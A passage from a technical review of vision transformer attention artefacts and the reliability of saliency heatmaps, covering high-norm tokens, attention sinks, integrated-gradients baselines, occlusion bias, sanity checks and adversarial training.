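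The retest also showed that a bright spot in an attention map need not be a high-norm token, although earlier work had treated the two as the same. In DINOv2-L, some patches received very large attention weights without having unusual norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only in DINOv2, the one family with published versions both with and without them. Registers removed the spots in those models and raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

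The hierarchical designs behaved differently. PVT's high-norm tokens were less useful for classification than its ordinary tokens, but their positions could be predicted from them every time, as would happen if high-norm tokens always appeared in the same place.

A percentage cutoff labels some tokens "high-norm" in every network, even one without real outliers. This affects *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), which studied layer 8 of DINOv2-S, a small model that probably has no true high-norm tokens. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a token's numbers down into separate features. Removing the five most active features from the top 2.37% of tokens changed the network's later representation by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers in the corresponding model. The small effect is therefore weak evidence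 about networks that do have high-norm tokens. The register result is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active features had nearly the same effect (47.05%).

### Attention sinks in vision-language models

Language models also tend to send attention to tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop or the marker that opens a text. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks, which *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) defines as tokens that consistently receive a large share of attention across layers.

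Vision-language models, which pass image tokens to a language model so that it can answer questions about a picture, also have sinks in the image. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to the image while it processes each word. Some patches received high attention whatever the word was, even though they had nothing to do with it. Most of these patches were in the background. Their tokens had extreme values at positions 1415 and 2533 in the list of numbers that represents each token, as does the token that marks the start of a text. The researchers infer that image sinks arise from a mechanism inherited from the language model.

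Blocking attention from the text to these image sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. In the OpenCLIP experiment, by contrast, suppressing high-norm tokens hurt performance, probably because OpenCLIP had lost the tokens that usually absorb its surplus attention, whereas the language model still had its text sinks.

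Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention on the sinks to other image tokens. When they did this only in the attention heads (parallel attention calculations) that focus most on image content, results improved on all the benchmarks they report. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about pictures, rose from 62.0% to 63.5%. When they made the change in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. Much of the attention on sinks therefore seems to be necessary, even if it carries no information about the picture.

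The image encoder can also cause stray attention. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the encoder of a different LLaVA model. The model's average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, while isolated spots disappeared from the language model's attention to the image.

Sinks can even have fixed locations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose attention kept returning to the same cells of its camera images. The cause was the position embeddings in its pretrained image encoder, SigLIP, where one cell's embedding had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. Newly added registers did not immediately replace these cells as sinks. After 60,000 training steps with registers and other added places for attention, the attention in one example map followed the bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for.

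### The case for lazy aggregation

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a by-product of a more general problem. They give each patch a score equal to the cosine similarity between its output token $x_p$ and the network's summary of the whole picture $Q$, which is usually the class token:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot Q}{\lVert x_p \rVert\, \lVert Q \rVert}$$

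Dividing by the norms removes any advantage a long token would have over a short one pointing in the same direction. A network's Point-in-Box score is the share of ImageNet pictures in which the highest-scoring patch falls inside the box drawn around the object.

| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
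| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| No labels (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | |

Registers removed the high norms but did not improve these scores. DINO's transformer had no high-norm tokens, yet its score was still far below the convolutional network's. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are not the root cause. Point-in-Box scores depend on the size of the boxes, since a randomly chosen patch would land inside a box covering 40% of the picture 40% of the time, so the gap between network types is more informative than the absolute values.

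Vision transformers' use of plain background patches has been attributed to a behaviour called lazy aggregation. An ImageNet label names the main object but not its location, and a photograph often has more background patches than object patches. Because attention connects every patch to every other, the network can spread evidence about the object to background patches and collect it there. In a transformer trained on labels, Point-in-Box stayed between about 0.42 and 0.44 throughout training while accuracy improved, so the background bias was present from the start.

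In the main test, the researchers removed patches from the input image and ran the network again. Removing the highest-scoring half barely affected ImageNet accuracy, and sometimes removal raised it by up to 1.2 points. Removing the lowest-scoring patches reduced accuracy far more, by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were gone.

Two other experiments changed the conditions that supposedly cause the behaviour. Larger patches, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%, raised Point-in-Box from 0.44 to 0.52 but lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%. Some of the Point-in-Box increase may have occurred because fewer background patches could rank first. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer raised the score of a smaller transformer from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

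The proposed remedy takes less computation. It builds the summary from patches whose features change little under a smoothing filter, a selection that tends to favour the object. In a network trained with labels, it raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% and removed the high norms. In a separate comparison, averaging seven selected values per feature instead of all 49 raised an object-location score from 15.8% to 32.1%, while accuracy went from 64.9% to 64.8%. A network can evidently classify well without gathering its summary from the background.

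### Storage, sink or shortcut

"Shortcut" means something different here than it does for black corners on skin photographs. A classifier that used the background to predict the label should do worse without it. In the masking experiment, accuracy held up without the high-scoring patches, which were mostly background. Shi and colleagues infer that information from the object had spread to the background patches. If they are right, the background tokens contain evidence from elsewhere in the picture, and the background's own pixels need not predict the label.

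The explanations predict different results when the contents of high-norm tokens are replaced with an average from other images. If the tokens store information that the network needs, the replacement should reduce its performance. It did not in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which favours the sink explanation for that model. Probes by Darcet and colleagues show that these tokens contain information about the whole image, but do not show that later layers use it. Tasks other than classification, or larger models such as DINOv2-G, might still depend on it.

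Lazy aggregation predicts that the summary will remain closest to background patches even after registers absorb the high norms, and that shorter-range attention or a more selective summary will reduce the effect. Experiments by Shi and colleagues support both predictions, but they measured a token's direction, whereas the storage and sink explanations mainly concern its length. The timing also differs, since high norms appeared a third of the way through DINOv2's training, while the background bias was present from the start in a label-trained network. Lazy aggregation could therefore explain where the summary comes from, and attention sinks could explain the high norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the origin of the high norms an open question.

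Researchers could test this more directly by taking the high-scoring background tokens from a picture of a cat, halfway through the network, and inserting them into a picture of a dog. If the prediction moved toward "cat", later layers must be using class evidence from those tokens. If nothing changed, the tokens' resemblance to the summary would be incidental. The same test on high-norm tokens would help show whether they store information or act as a sink.

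Researchers could test whether the background itself provides the evidence by training the network on objects pasted onto randomly assigned backgrounds. High scores should still fall on the background if lazy aggregation causes them, because whole-image labels and long-range attention are enough to produce them. If they come from a dataset shortcut, they should disappear, because the background would no longer predict the label.

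### What a bright spot on an empty area can mean

A vision transformer can therefore give a lot of attention to an empty area even when the dataset has no fault. High-norm tokens tend to form in uniform areas near the edge of an image, such as the black corner of a skin photograph. High attention to that corner would be unsurprising even if dark corners were equally common in images of melanomas and harmless lesions.

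The network may even have discarded most of the bright patch's own content. Jiang and colleagues showed this with pictures of objects that had a misleading word written on them. The word fooled CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, in 50.5% of cases. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they painted over the word (7.6%).

An architectural cause does not rule out a dataset artefact. A transformer trained on the skin-lesion collection could use a dark corner as a sink and also learn its association with melanoma. Moving the high norm to a test-time register would clean up the attention map, but the association would remain in the data.

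## Can the heatmap itself be wrong about an empty region?

A heatmap can leave out an empty region that the network relies on, and it can highlight one that hardly affects the prediction. Black areas are especially easy to miss because many explanation methods use black to represent a missing pixel.

### How a black area disappears

Gradient times input always scores a zero-valued pixel as zero. The plain gradient does not have this problem, but it can miss a region because of saturation. When a network is very confident, its score has often levelled off, so a small change to any pixel barely affects it. The gradient is then close to zero even in a region whose complete removal would change the prediction.

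Integrated gradients, a widely used method, avoids saturation by comparing the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, usually an all-black image. A program blends the baseline into the image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies it by the difference between the two pixel values:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

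The pixel scores add up to the whole difference between the two class scores, $S(x) - S(x')$. But $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the pixel has the baseline colour.

A two-pixel example shows the effect. Suppose the melanoma score is $S = 3(1 - x_1) + x_2$, where $x_1$ is a pixel in the corner and $x_2$ is a pixel in the lesion, each ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A picture with a black corner and a mid-grey lesion, $(0,\ 0.5)$, scores 3.5, and the black corner contributes 3 of those points.

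| Method | Corner | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline | 1.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 3 | −0.5 |

An all-black picture also gets 3 points for its corner, so comparing the image with it gives the corner no credit. The map is correct as a comparison, but reading it as a summary of the evidence would suggest that the network used only the lesion. With a mid-grey baseline, the lesion disappears from the map instead.

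A dark corner in a real photograph is rarely exactly zero, but the problem remains. If the corner pixels have a value of 5 on a 0 to 255 scale and pale skin has a value of 200, the skin gets 40 times the score for the same gradient.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* using Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. Any other constant colour has the same effect on areas of that colour. They point out that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, since a method should not give credit to missing features. But black may be a meaningful value. Similarly, in a medical dataset, a baseline of zero would give no importance to a blood sugar level of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

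They also describe a set of handwritten digit images, each with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness, $255 \times y/9$, encodes the digit $y$. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. The patch is black for the digit 0, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the patch a score of zero, even though its blackness identifies the digit.

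*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (Brocki and Chung, 2020) reports the same fault in Rectified Gradients, a method that tries to produce cleaner maps by discarding small signals on the way back through the network, then multiplies the result by the input. Brocki and Chung put a black box on a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a small convolutional network to recognise which ones had it. The network was 99.8% accurate, and the box was the only clue to the answer, yet Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the box a score of zero. In a separate experiment with portraits, the method highlighted the area around a pair of sunglasses instead of the dark lenses.

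Rescaling the pixels shifts the problem to a different colour. Many ImageNet networks take values from −0.5 to 0.5, where mid-grey is zero. Brocki and Chung found that Rectified Gradients then suppressed the grey plumage of owls. Black is −0.5 on this scale, as far from zero as a pixel can be, so gradient times input would give a black pixel a score five times the magnitude of that for a pixel at 0.1 with the same gradient. The same black border can therefore vanish from a map or dominate it, depending on how the developer scaled the image.

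Brocki and Chung solve this by leaving out the final multiplication. This makes the black box visible again, but the map then measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to the score.

### Other fill values

Occlusion has the same limitation, because covering a black corner with a black square changes nothing. LIME, which hides many combinations of regions, also misses black areas if it uses a black fill. Even with another colour, covering one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. If any one of four dark corners is enough for the prediction, hiding a single corner has no effect.

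Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines for integrated gradients. One gives each pixel the permitted value farthest from its original value, so a black pixel becomes white. No pixel then matches its baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it represents missing evidence poorly.

A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, though it seems a more natural baseline. Blurring barely changes the pixels inside a plain border, so this baseline gives them almost no credit, whatever their colour. For finding spurious focus on empty regions, it is arguably worse than a black baseline, which misses only black regions.

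Random noise avoids a systematic gap, although some pixels will match their baseline by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces that problem. Expected gradients, a related method, uses randomly chosen training images as baselines:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In the skin-lesion collection, about 27% of the photographs have dark corners. Used as baselines, these photographs would contribute little to a dark corner's score, but the other 73% could still show its influence. If every training picture had the same black border, the border would score zero, but it also could not help predict the label.

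Expected gradients takes more computation and may produce more false alarms. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how fast the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The result therefore depends partly on whether the test and the method use the same substitute for a missing pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline.

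### Bright areas that the method creates

Gradient maps tend to be speckled, and some of the speckles fall on plain background. They also emphasise edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using a very simple network that applies one 3 by 3 pixel filter, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it give a positive result. The pattern of positive results is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. A bright line where a black border meets the photograph may therefore have nothing to do with training.

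Several methods reduce the noise in such maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image, and Google PAIR squared the gradients to emphasise the largest ones. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) changes the least important pixels first on the way from the baseline to the image, which leaves less noise outside the object. But a cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate. Brocki and Chung note that a network may base its prediction on a few scattered pixels, in which case a noisy map would be right.

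The display can also exaggerate a weak result. Most programs divide each map by its own largest value before colouring it, so a pixel that scores 0.02 in one map looks as bright as a pixel that scores 2 in another, if each is the highest in its map. An empty corner can look bright just because nothing else in the picture scored higher. Sturmfels and colleagues cap their maps at the 99th percentile, which prevents a few extreme pixels from hiding everything else, but in an image of 224 by 224 pixels this cap gives about 500 pixels full brightness. Using the same scale for all the images would keep weak maps dim.

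Grad-CAM has different problems because it works on a coarse grid. It calculates one weight per filter map and keeps only positive totals:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad M(i,j) = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k\,A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. Suppose a filter responds with a value of 1 in two cells, one on the lesion and one on the border, but the score depends only on the lesion cell, with gradients of 2 and 0. The weight is their average, 1, so both cells get the same score. This cannot happen in networks that simply average the last grid before a final weighted sum, because every cell then has the same gradient. It can happen in VGG16, which has further layers that treat each position differently.

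Enlarging the grid blurs the location further. If a lesion cell is fully bright and the neighbouring corner cell is zero, ordinary interpolation gives their boundary half brightness, and the brightness reaches zero only at the centre of the corner cell. The features in each cell also depend on a much larger part of the picture than the cell covers.

Zero padding is another source of bright edges. A filter at the edge of an image needs values from outside it, and most convolutional networks supply zeros, so the network can respond to a border that is not in the photograph. For example, a common edge-detecting filter has 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight surrounding positions. On an image of a white wall where every pixel is 1, it gives $8 - 8 = 0$ in the middle. Along the edge, only five of the neighbours are inside the image, so it gives $8 - 5 = 3$. In the corner, only three are, so it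 gives $8 - 3 = 5$.

On a 7 by 7 grid, 24 of the 49 cells are on the edge, so a 3 by 3 filter takes part of its input from padding at almost half of the positions. The resulting responses are real, and a network can learn to use them, but they can appear in every image regardless of its class. A simple check is to make a heatmap for a plain grey image. If the same edges light up, padding is a more likely cause than anything in the photograph.

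### Black patches as unfamiliar input

Occlusion changes the picture and measures the effect, which seems more direct than using gradients, but the network may respond to the black square itself because a photograph with a black square is a new kind of picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares does resemble.

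ResNet-50's prediction often changed even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little relation to the original one. An occlusion map made with black patches can therefore mark plain background as important just because a black square there changes the prediction.

Skin photographs are especially vulnerable to this error. When Pewton and Yap pasted black corners onto a photograph of a harmless lesion, the network's prediction changed to melanoma. Covering healthy skin with a black square might also raise the melanoma score, in which case an occlusion map would mark that skin as evidence against melanoma.

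To measure the effect on LIME, Jain and colleagues produced maps with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random selections of patches would. The usual test of a map is to remove its top patches and check whether the prediction changes. This test also failed, because removing patches chosen by the network's own map, by another network's map or at random changed the network's predictions at about the same rate.

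Vision transformers can avoid this problem. Jain and colleagues left out a patch's token instead of painting the patch black. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when its prediction did change, the new one was usually related. The LIME maps no longer depended on a fill colour, and removing their top patches changed the prediction faster than removing random ones. The method may still cause false alarms if it leaves out a high-norm token that the network needs to absorb surplus attention.

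Training ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out largely solved the problem, but the map then explains the retrained network, which may not share the original's shortcuts.

Another option is to replace the missing area with something realistic. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is needed, using a classifier with two features. Setting one feature to zero moves many points into a region with no training data, where the decision boundary is partly arbitrary. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so the removed feature looks essential even if the other one would have been enough. Their method trains a second network to reconstruct a complete image from the selected pixels before the original classifier sees it. This keeps the input closer to the training images, but the result also depends on what the second network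 fills in.

### Maps from a network with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for explanation methods. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers and made the map again. In the main version, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until every layer was random. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

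The tests included Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on digits and clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both guided methods produced outlines similar to those from an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network.

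With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the maps for trained and random networks still looked alike when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. Multiplication by the image explains both results. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and the image is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random gradients drawn from a standard normal distribution. The two signed maps have an expected correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58 because both maps are zero on the same black pixels.

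In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights. They trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared the maps with those of normally trained networks. Gradient maps changed again, but gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the shape of the digit against an empty black background. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for evidence that the network had learned to recognise the digit and ignore the background.

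The test gives good reason to distrust a method that fails it, but a pass is only weak evidence that the method works. A useless map of random numbers calculated from the weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights did. The test is also unsuited to finding the blind spot for black, because a method with that blind spot gives black pixels a score of zero in both networks.

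Whether a method fails the comparison with a random network can also depend on the images. Sturmfels and colleagues constructed digit images with scattered noise whose brightness encoded the class. Expected gradients produced similar maps for a random network and for a trained one with over 99% accuracy, most likely because the trained network used pixels scattered across the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested networks on pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and produced maps that differed from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the original test gives no clear reason to prefer either method over the other.

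The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new vision transformer designed to be easier to interpret. Randomizing the model's weights changed the maps greatly, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they mark the right regions.

### Tests with a known answer

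A stronger test uses a network that is already known to rely on a certain part of the image. Adding a mark to the images of one class doesn't establish that reliance, because the network could still use the original object. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to earlier tests, including the one in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019).

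Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, randomly gave each photograph one of two labels, and then altered only those with the positive label. The alteration was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Since the bird no longer predicted the label, a network could achieve much better than 50% accuracy only by detecting the alteration.

The researchers trained 100 networks, of which 70% exceeded 95% test accuracy. For those networks, they measured how much of the map's total score lay inside the altered region $R$:

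$$\text{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

The share of each method's score that fell in the altered region should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods reached that consistently. SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by averaging over many combinations of visible and hidden regions, did better than gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. Its share averaged 69%. The altered region covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random map would have averaged 40%. For most methods, the share did not reliably rise as a network became more accurate during training, although the network must have been relying more on the alteration.

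The measure is rather strict, because faint noise over a large area adds up. If a watermark covers 5% of a picture and each of its pixels scores ten times as much as a pixel elsewhere, its share of the total score is only $0.5/1.45$, or about 34%. A viewer would probably still notice the watermark in the heatmap. Google PAIR used a more forgiving measure, counting how many of the 0.5% highest-scoring pixels fell on the watermark.

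The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence led to the prediction. For empty regions, this matters more than the averages do, because an unmarked corner looks empty and the network may be using that emptiness. More conspicuous alterations were not consistently easier to find, except for SHAP with watermarks, but the methods were no better at finding the subtle artefacts that people most need help with.

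Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it to interpret a real network. The test is to train a network that must rely on a known feature, then check that the method highlights that feature. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further by making the whole test environment synthetic, so that the correct explanation is certain. The paper acknowledges that such settings are primitive compared with real images and networks.

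### When the user doesn't suspect the fault

In practice, the user doesn't know in advance where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. Then they added the same feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this switched the prediction to the marked class in more than 85% of cases, and as sound if it did so in less than 10% of cases for every feature and class.

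To compare maps, they used structural similarity, a measure of visual resemblance that is 1 for identical images and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for plain gradients and the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
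| Faulty against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Maps of faulty networks highlighted the tag, but maps of sound networks highlighted it almost as much, and for the dogs they resembled the ideal map of the tag even more closely than the faulty networks' maps did. A tag has sharp edges, which gradient methods tend to emphasise anyway. A bright tag, or the bright edge of a black border, is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it unless the same area is darker in the map of a comparable network without the shortcut.

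The scores for untagged images are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps would not alert a user to the problem, but by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. It would help to know how much the maps of two networks without the problem differ from each other. Still, a user who saw an unexplained difference would not suspect a tag that isn't in the picture. For the blurred background, all the methods had difficulty even when the blur was present.

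The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who knew nothing about possible spurious signals gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without an explanation. The maps seem to have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Warning participants about spurious signals did not change the median for SmoothGrad. The rating fell to 2 only when warned participants used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses in advance.

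The second classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* partly addresses this problem, because it could identify a faulty network from maps that looked normal to people. But training such a classifier requires maps from networks already known to be faulty or sound, which ordinary users do not have.

### Blind spots and false alarms by method

The answers for black pixels in this table assume that black has the value zero, except where stated.

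| Method | Can it show reliance on black pixels? | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes, unless the score is saturated | Speckles on plain areas; outlines of borders and tags |
| Gradient times input | No; yes if rescaling gives black another value | Areas far from zero, including black borders after rescaling |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | No | Noise outside the object |
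| Integrated gradients, blurred baseline | Mostly only near edges | Fine detail and sharp edges |
| Expected gradients, training images as baselines | Yes, if other training images are not black there | Irrelevant background |
| Rectified Gradients | No | Brighter areas around a dark object |
| Guided Backpropagation | Not reliably | Outlines that hardly depend on the network's weights |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, but only roughly where | Glow from neighbouring cells; responses to padding |
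| Occlusion or LIME, black fill | No | Plain areas where a black patch confuses the network |
| Leaving out tokens in a vision transformer | Yes | Background tokens that absorb surplus attention |

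## Where should a well-trained network's explanation fall?

The smallest change that flips an ordinary deep network's answer looks like noise, even when the network relies on task-relevant features. A change in an empty corner is therefore not reliable evidence of spurious focus. People who use heatmaps and counterfactual images often expect a good network's explanations to stay on the object, with the smallest change altering task-relevant features and leaving empty areas alone. This expectation holds fairly well for a classifier that adds up weighted pixels. Researchers have tried to make it hold for deep networks by training them differently or by restricting which changes count, but those restrictions can themselves determine where the change falls.

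### The smallest change for a weighted sum

Take a classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ that answers "melanoma" when the score is positive and "not melanoma" when it is negative. A change $\delta$ reaches the decision boundary when it brings the score to zero, which requires $w \cdot \delta = -f(x)$. Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w$ makes the change larger without affecting the score. The smallest change therefore has the form $\delta = t\,w$, and solving for $t$ gives

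$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Its length is $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert$, and a slightly longer step crosses the boundary. Each pixel changes in proportion to its weight, so the share of the squared change that falls inside a region $R$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose the object has three pixels with a weight of 2 each, and the corner is one pixel with a weight of 0.5. The corner gets $0.25/12.25$, or 2%, of the squared change. If the corner's weight is 3 instead, it gets $9/21$, or 43%. Small weights also add up over a large area. A corner of 1,000 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each would get 45%, although no single pixel would look important. A high share doesn't prove that the corner predicts the label, because a suppressor also has weight.

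These figures depend on measuring the size of a change by its squared length. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also give the solution for other measures. For the example with four pixels, the corner's share of the squared change is:

| What the search minimises | Corner weight 0.5 | Corner weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of the squared changes | 2% | 43% |
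| Largest change to any pixel | 25% | 25% |

Minimising the sum of absolute changes alters only the pixel with the largest weight. A corner pixel with a weight of 1.9 would stay unchanged, although the classifier depends on it almost as much as on each object pixel. Minimising the largest change alters every pixel by the same amount, so the result shows only the signs of the weights.

### Why deep networks break the pattern

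Close to a given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its input pixels, with the gradient as the weights. These weights vary from image to image, so DeepFool works in steps. It computes the smallest change that would switch the predicted class under this approximation, applies it, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. With more than two classes, it uses the difference between the scores of two classes and moves toward the nearest boundary.

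The resulting changes are tiny. For GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, their average length was 0.19% of the image's length. If a typical pixel value is 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, this is about a quarter of a brightness level per pixel. The averages were 2.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 20% for one trained on handwritten digits. In one example, an ImageNet picture of a whale was classified as a turtle after the change, though it still looked like a whale to a person. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, so smaller ones may exist.

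Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to explain how such changes can arise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than guessing, but the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

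A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, but is easy to fool. For an image whose average is 0.03, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary lowers each of the 10,000 features by 0.03, or 3% of its standard deviation. Nobody would notice this change, which is spread evenly across the picture. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their model, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right when an adversary can shift every feature by $2\eta$.

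The gradient of a single class score can be uninformative for a different reason. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that someone can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function $g(x)$ to the raw score of every class. The final probabilities don't change, because $g$ cancels out:

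$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

But the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of $g$. If $g$ depended only on a black corner, a gradient map of the raw "melanoma" score would highlight the corner even though $g$ had no effect on any prediction. Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores avoids this problem because $g$ cancels.

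### Networks trained against small changes

Adversarial training makes a network resistant to small changes. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the change within a set limit that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people would notice. Making larger changes to an image along these networks' gradients produced pictures that people could often recognise as another class. Adversarially trained networks were usually somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones when the training set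 was large.

Later measurements support the visual impression. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), the correlation between gradient maps and image edges was +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for ordinary ones, although both kinds of map highlighted the same object. Training a network to have gradients that follow edges gave it about 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that gradients also focus more on relevant elements in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. However, gradients that follow edges don't necessarily follow the object, since the rim of a black border is also an edge.

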